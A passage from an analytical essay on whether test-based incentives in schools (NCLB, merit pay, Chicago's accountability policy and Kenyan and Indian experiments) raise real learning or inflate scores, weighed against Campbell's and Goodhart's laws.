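In the final version of their paper, Dee and Jacob (2011) again reported that NCLB had an effect of 0.23 in fourth-grade mathematics and none in fourth-grade reading. They also found some improvement in eighth-grade mathematics, especially among low-achieving students.

Pham, Nguyen and Springer have since combined 37 studies of merit pay in *Teacher Merit Pay*, and the average effect in the 26 American ones was 0.043 standard deviations. That is almost the same as in Nashville, but with many more teachers the researchers could distinguish it from zero. Kansas State University announced the result in *Education researcher finds teacher merit pay program improves student outcomes* (2020) as a plain "yes" to the question of whether merit pay raises scores. The effect is still only about half of 0.08, and where the scores came from tests that determined teachers'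 pay, the real gain in learning may be smaller.

In 2011 the committee found no research on penalising individual teachers for their students' results. The Obama administration was then pushing states to evaluate teachers more strictly, partly by test scores, and states did so at different times. In *Taking Teacher Evaluation to Scale*, Bleiberg, Brunner and colleagues (2025) used those differences in timing to estimate the effect. They found no average effect, with estimates precise enough to rule out a gain as small as 0.017. According to The Hechinger Report, student performance improved in about six states and fell in about six others. In a 2023 working paper, Bleiberg and colleagues found little sign that more rigorous systems worked better and listed political opposition and schools' limited capacity among the possible reasons for the failure.

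The argument about NCLB has revived because American scores have fallen. Congress replaced the law in 2015 with one that left most decisions about penalties to the states. The New York Times' *Why U.S. Test Scores Are in a ‘Generation-Long Decline’* (2026) reported that, over the previous decade, reading scores had dropped in 83 percent of school districts with data and math scores in 70 percent. Thomas Kane, who had left the committee before its final deliberations, co-wrote a report on the decline. In a statement released with the report and quoted by Good Morning America, he said that a "learning recession" began when policymakers switched off test-based accountability and social media took over children's lives. Martin West, vice chair of the board that oversees NAEP, said in Education Week (2025) that there was "good evidence" that accountability had driven much of the earlier progress.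 A New York Times essay observed that by 2026 the decline was encouraging calls to bring back something like NCLB.

The timing fits, but it proves little, because phones and social media spread while federal pressure was easing, and then the pandemic closed schools. Pressure eased across the whole country, so there is no comparison group, and the committee would have excluded the decline from chapter 4. Scores can also recover without federal penalties. Education Week (2026) reported that nine-year-olds' reading and mathematics scores had risen again, with the largest gains among the weakest students, while thirteen-year-olds had made no progress.

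The earlier estimates also make it hard to blame the whole decline on the end of NCLB. Reading scores fell in more districts than mathematics scores did, yet Dee and Jacob found that the law had raised only mathematics scores, though Lee's meta-analysis, covering the 1990s, found no significant difference between the two subjects. Some of the declines are also too large for this explanation. In a third of districts, students now read a full grade level below where they were in 2015. Hanushek equated half a standard deviation with roughly two years of learning, so one grade level is about 0.25 standard deviations. Losing the entire gain of 0.08 would explain about a third of that.

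## How well does the report support Campbell's and Goodhart's laws?

The National Research Council committee quoted Campbell's law before presenting any results from incentive programmes, and most of the examples around the quotation come from other kinds of work. Programmers write longer programs when employers reward length, chief executives manipulate earnings reports when their rewards depend on earnings, and college recruiters encourage unqualified students to apply because rejecting them makes the college look more selective. These examples make the law plausible, but none comes from the achievement estimates in chapter 4.

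In their summary of the study in Issues in Science and Technology, Hout, Elliott and Frueh explained how narrow teaching inflates scores, but they didn't name either law or give a figure for the inflation. Koretz had made the connection more directly in a 2010 presentation, quoted in a Fordham Institute commentary on Campbell's law in schools. He argued that "a primary cause of Campbell's Law is incomplete measurement of desired outcomes". The committee's chapter on tests follows the same reasoning.

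Only the report's finding of inflated scores supports Campbell's and Goodhart's laws, although the usual summary, which pairs it with small learning gains, can make both findings look like support.

### Why small gains are not enough

A small gain on a low-stakes test might mean that teachers coached students instead of teaching them, or that the incentive changed nothing. In New York City, researchers offered fourth- and seventh-graders cash for good results on interim tests. The average effect on the state tests, for which students earned no cash, was 0.01 standard deviations. The committee had no results for the interim tests, so we can't tell from this evidence whether the cash inflated those scores.

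Sometimes incentives failed to raise scores even on the tests they were tied to. When Chicago schools tried the Teacher Advancement Program, a reform package that includes performance pay, the average effect on the tests that helped determine teachers' pay was −0.02. Such cases are slight evidence against the idea that people will always find a way to raise a measure once money depends on it.

To support the laws, a study has to compare gains on high-stakes tests with gains on low-stakes tests. Brian Jacob did this in *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* (2007) and found considerable score inflation in several states, including some with quite different testing systems. The committee listed the paper among its evidence that gains do not always carry over, but it never combined such studies into an overall estimate of inflation. Its summary table gives only one average effect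 per study, which leaves out the gap between the two kinds of test.

In one case the committee assumed inflation without measuring it. An experiment in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh randomly assigned schools to receive either teacher bonuses or extra resources that cost about the same. Scores rose by 0.19 standard deviations with bonuses and 0.09 with resources. The committee called a comparison invalid because the bonuses had probably inflated scores, although the study had no low-stakes test in the rewarded subjects to check this. The precaution was reasonable, but citing the Indian result as evidence of inflation would be circular.

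### Three programmes with both kinds of test

For only three of the fifteen programmes could the committee report a gain on the high-stakes test and another on a low-stakes test of the same subjects. The effects, in standard deviations, were:

| Programme | High-stakes test | Low-stakes test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, mathematics | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Kenya, prizes for teachers | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
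| Kenya, scholarships for girls | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.01 |

The last column is a simple subtraction. The committee did not calculate these gaps or give a margin of error for them.

In 1996 Chicago began threatening low-scoring schools with reorganisation. It also held back third-, sixth- and eighth-graders who failed the Iowa Test of Basic Skills and failed again after summer school. The share of students repeating those grades rose from 1–2 percent to 10–20 percent. According to Education Next's *High Stakes in Chicago*, the city put 71 elementary schools on probation in the first year, and their staff were extremely worried about their jobs.

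Students also took a state test, the Illinois Goals Assessment Program, which the city did not use in its decisions. Jacob compared the two tests in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*. By 2000, mathematics scores on the Iowa test were about 0.3 standard deviations above what earlier trends predicted. But Illinois replaced the state test in 1999, so the comparison covers only the first two years, when the gains were 0.11 on the Iowa test and 0.04 on the state test. Comparing the later 0.3 with 0.04 would greatly exaggerate the inflation.

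The average of 0.04 also combines results that differed by grade. Eighth-graders gained about 0.2 on the state test, while third- and sixth-graders gained little or did worse. So there is good evidence that the oldest students really learned.

The state test was not entirely neutral either. Until about 1995 it was the test Chicago schools cared about, because newspapers compared schools' results and the state used them to put weak schools on a watch list. Teachers may have stopped preparing students for it once the city attached penalties to the Iowa test. State scores would then have risen more slowly even if students were learning just as much, and the gap between the two tests would overstate the inflation. The data also differed, because in the working-paper version of the study Jacob had individual students' scores on the Iowa test but only school averages on the state test.

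An experiment in Kenya gives a cleaner comparison. *Teacher Incentives in Developing Countries* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2008) describes how a Dutch charity randomly chose 50 of 100 rural primary schools to compete for prizes over two years. Teachers of grades four to eight could win a suit, tableware, a tea set or bedding, worth between 21 and 43 percent of a month's salary. Schools won either for high average scores on the district exams or for the largest improvement in scores.

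The charity wanted to stop schools from keeping weak students away from the exam, so it gave absent students very low marks. On most papers an absent student received 15, while one who guessed every answer would get about 25. A school could therefore improve its result by persuading a student to sit the exam, and participation rose by 7 percentage points. *Teacher Incentives* (2010), the final version of the study, reported that most of the gains were in the measures used in the prize formula.

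Scores on the district exams did not change significantly in the first year but rose by 0.14 standard deviations in the second, for an average effect of 0.09. The average effect on separate tests that the charity gave was 0.01. The advantage on the district exams also faded after the prizes ended.

Glewwe and colleagues had observers in the schools, so they could see what teachers did differently. Teachers were absent as often as before, set no more homework and taught the same way. But they held more exam preparation sessions outside normal lessons, and there was some evidence that students left fewer multiple-choice questions blank. J-PAL, a research network that runs and summarises randomised trials, also linked the higher scores to test-taking strategies and cramming.

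The charity's tests had a somewhat different format, so students may have learned things that only the district exams measured. Glewwe and colleagues found little evidence of real learning, but they did not rule it out.

**Scholarships for Kenyan girls.** A second experiment in the same two districts, Busia and Teso, also used the district exams but rewarded students and their parents. In 64 randomly chosen schools, sixth-grade girls who scored in the top 15 percent won money for school fees and supplies for the next two years.

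The figures of 0.20 and 0.19 are less comparable than they look. The first is an average of six estimates, some for both districts and some for Busia alone. The second covers only the first group of girls in Busia, who took the low-stakes test a year after they had competed. Teso was no longer included by then, after mistrust of the charity and a fatal lightning strike at a school had disrupted the programme there.

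In a fairer comparison, the same Busia girls in that later year were 0.24 standard deviations ahead on the district exam and 0.19 ahead on the low-stakes test, so about four-fifths of the gain carried over. Girls who had not won a scholarship gained as well.

Teacher attendance may partly explain why the Kenyan scholarship programme produced learning while the teacher-prize programme mostly produced exam practice. Attendance rose by about 5 percentage points in the scholarship schools but did not improve in the schools that competed for teacher prizes. Parents and girls may have pressed teachers to turn up, though the committee did not establish this. The contrast between the programmes fits Baker's point about correlation at the margin.

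### Other explanations for the gap

Students may not try very hard on a test that doesn't count. If they try equally little every year, this lowers their scores but not their gains, so it can't create a gap in gains. A gap can arise if their effort changes, as it probably did in Chicago.

Jacob compared students' answers to identical Iowa test questions before and after the policy. In reading, the share of correct answers rose by 3.6 percentage points on the first fifth of the test and by 6.7 points on the last fifth, so students seem to have concentrated for longer. They also left fewer questions blank, but Jacob calculated that guessing could explain at most 10 to 15 percent of the gains.

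Score gains from extra concentration count as inflation under the usual definition. But if a student used to give up near the end of the test and now finishes it, the new score reflects their knowledge better than the old one did. Neither law describes this case, in which the stakes make the score more accurate but make comparisons with earlier scores less reliable.

The state mathematics test also had fewer plain calculations than the Iowa test and reportedly put more emphasis on problem-solving. On the Iowa test, the share of correct answers rose by 3.9 points for basic skills but only 1.7 for more complex ones. Students improved by 5.7 points on calculations with fractions but not at all on choosing strategies for word problems. Getting better at fractions is real learning, so whether the higher score was inflated depends on how much of the subject should consist of solving problems. Under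 the committee's definition of a domain, the people who set the curriculum make that judgement.

Both of these differences could make inflation look larger than it was, but another problem could make it look smaller. The National Research Council committee warned that teaching the parts of a subject that are easiest to test can distort low-stakes scores too. Chicago's two tests were both timed and multiple-choice, so practice for one could help with the other. The Kenyan girls may also have become better at exams in general. A gain that carries over to a second test is more convincing, but both tests may miss the same part of the subject.

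### Does the score mislead, or does it become useless?

Campbell's and Goodhart's laws each have a weak and a strong reading. The weak reading is that a measure overstates progress once people have a reason to raise it, and the strong reading is that it then stops carrying useful information. Strathern's phrase "ceases to be a good measure" could mean either, while Goodhart's word "collapse" suggests the strong one.

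The weak reading has good support. Gains shrank on the second test in Chicago and almost vanished under the Kenyan teacher prizes. Random assignment makes it likely that the prizes caused the difference in Kenya. Comparisons from Kentucky, Texas and other states also support the weak reading. But the girls' scholarships show that inflation can be small, so the weak reading describes only a common tendency.

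The causal evidence also shows a milder effect than the best-known cases suggest. In Texas, the gap between state and NAEP gains in fourth-grade reading was at least 0.16 standard deviations, about twice the gap in Chicago or under the teacher prizes. The Texas figure covers four years and the others two, which may explain some of the difference. The report's causal review includes neither the Texas study, which had no comparison group, nor the Kentucky study. Anyone who cites the report for dramatic score inflation is therefore relying on its survey of other research in chapter 3.

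These programmes provide little support for Campbell's claim that more weight on an indicator brings more corruption. Chicago threatened to reorganise schools and made thousands of children repeat a year, yet about a third of the mathematics gain carried over. In Kenya, where the stakes were lower and a teacher might win a tea set, almost none of the gain carried over. The programmes differ in too many ways for this comparison to refute Campbell, but they don't show a steady relationship between stakes and score inflation.

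The strong reading has much less support. A study by the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, compared schools' results on high- and low-stakes tests in two states and seven school districts, which together had 9 percent of the country's public school students. Results on the two kinds of test were very strongly correlated. In Florida, whose high-stakes programme the institute described as the most aggressive in the country, year-to-year gains were also very strongly correlated.

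The institute concluded that Florida's test accurately measured schools' effects on students. That goes too far, because a correlation can't detect score inflation that is the same at every school. But the finding does count against the strong reading of the laws. If high-stakes scores had lost all connection with learning, they could not have predicted so well which schools would do better on another test.

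The Kenyan teacher prizes come closest to the collapse that Goodhart's law describes. District exam scores rose, but the increase contained almost no information about learning, so an official who saw only those scores would have wrongly thought the programme was working. This applies only to the change in scores. A student with a high mark on the exam may still have known more than one with a low mark, and the experiment gives no reason to think otherwise.

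Officials can also revise a measure that has been distorted. The committee gave the example of a 1982 federal law that rewarded job training centres for placing people in work and for the starting wages of those they placed. Centres responded by favouring applicants with strong work histories. The government then added measures that gave weight to people with weaker histories and to changes in earnings, and the successor programme used 17 measures. The committee presented this as the normal development of an incentive system, consistent with its view that distortion alone is no reason to abandon one.

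### Did other subjects suffer?

If incentives distort teaching as Campbell predicted, results in subjects that don't count should fall.

In India, the teacher bonuses depended on mathematics and language scores, but students in the bonus schools also scored 0.14 standard deviations higher in science and social studies. The gains were statistically significant in both subjects and both years. Better reading and arithmetic probably help students in other lessons. The result also suggests that much of the gain of 0.19 standard deviations in the rewarded subjects was real, even though the committee suspected inflation.

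Chicago's science and social studies scores also rose, and the committee saw no sign of a trade-off between subjects. But gains in reading and mathematics were two to four times as large, and low-achieving students made significantly smaller gains in science and social studies than their classmates. Jacob thought schools were shifting resources towards the subjects that counted, particularly for these students. The two interpretations are compatible, because weaker students may have lost some science teaching to extra reading and mathematics even if science teaching did not get worse for the average student. Dee and Jacob's NCLB study found no significant effect on science.

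Test scores in other subjects are only a partial check on Campbell's prediction. The studies of teaching that the committee cited found narrower lessons, but also longer teaching hours and more training for teachers, both of which policymakers wanted.

Chicago may be an example of the kind of harm Campbell had in mind. Many special education students' scores did not count towards a school's rating, which gave teachers a reason to place weak students in those programmes. The share of students in special education rose from 11.6 to 13.9 percent after the policy began. If teachers moved children for this reason, they changed those children's schooling to improve a number, much as Campbell's police officers used confessions to improve theirs. But these figures only compare the share before and after the policy began, so other changes in the city's schools could account for the increase.

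### What happened to students later

Students' outcomes as adults can help show whether their higher scores reflected learning, and this check doesn't depend on a second test. A student whose score rose because of coaching should benefit little from the higher score at work, unless employers or colleges reward the score itself.

The National Research Council committee found very little research of this kind. Dee and Jacob's 2007 study of exit exams found no overall effect on college attendance, employment or earnings. In the Texas programme that paid for good Advanced Placement results, the number of students going to college rose by 5.3 percent. That is more encouraging than higher exam scores alone, but the payments were only one part of the programme.

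Neither study shows whether inflated scores and real ones affect students' later lives differently. To find out, researchers would have to follow students from programmes such as the two in Kenya, where they already know how much of each gain appeared on another test. The committee listed the link between incentives, employment and wages as a research priority, and asked specifically whether people whose scores had risen went on to earn more.
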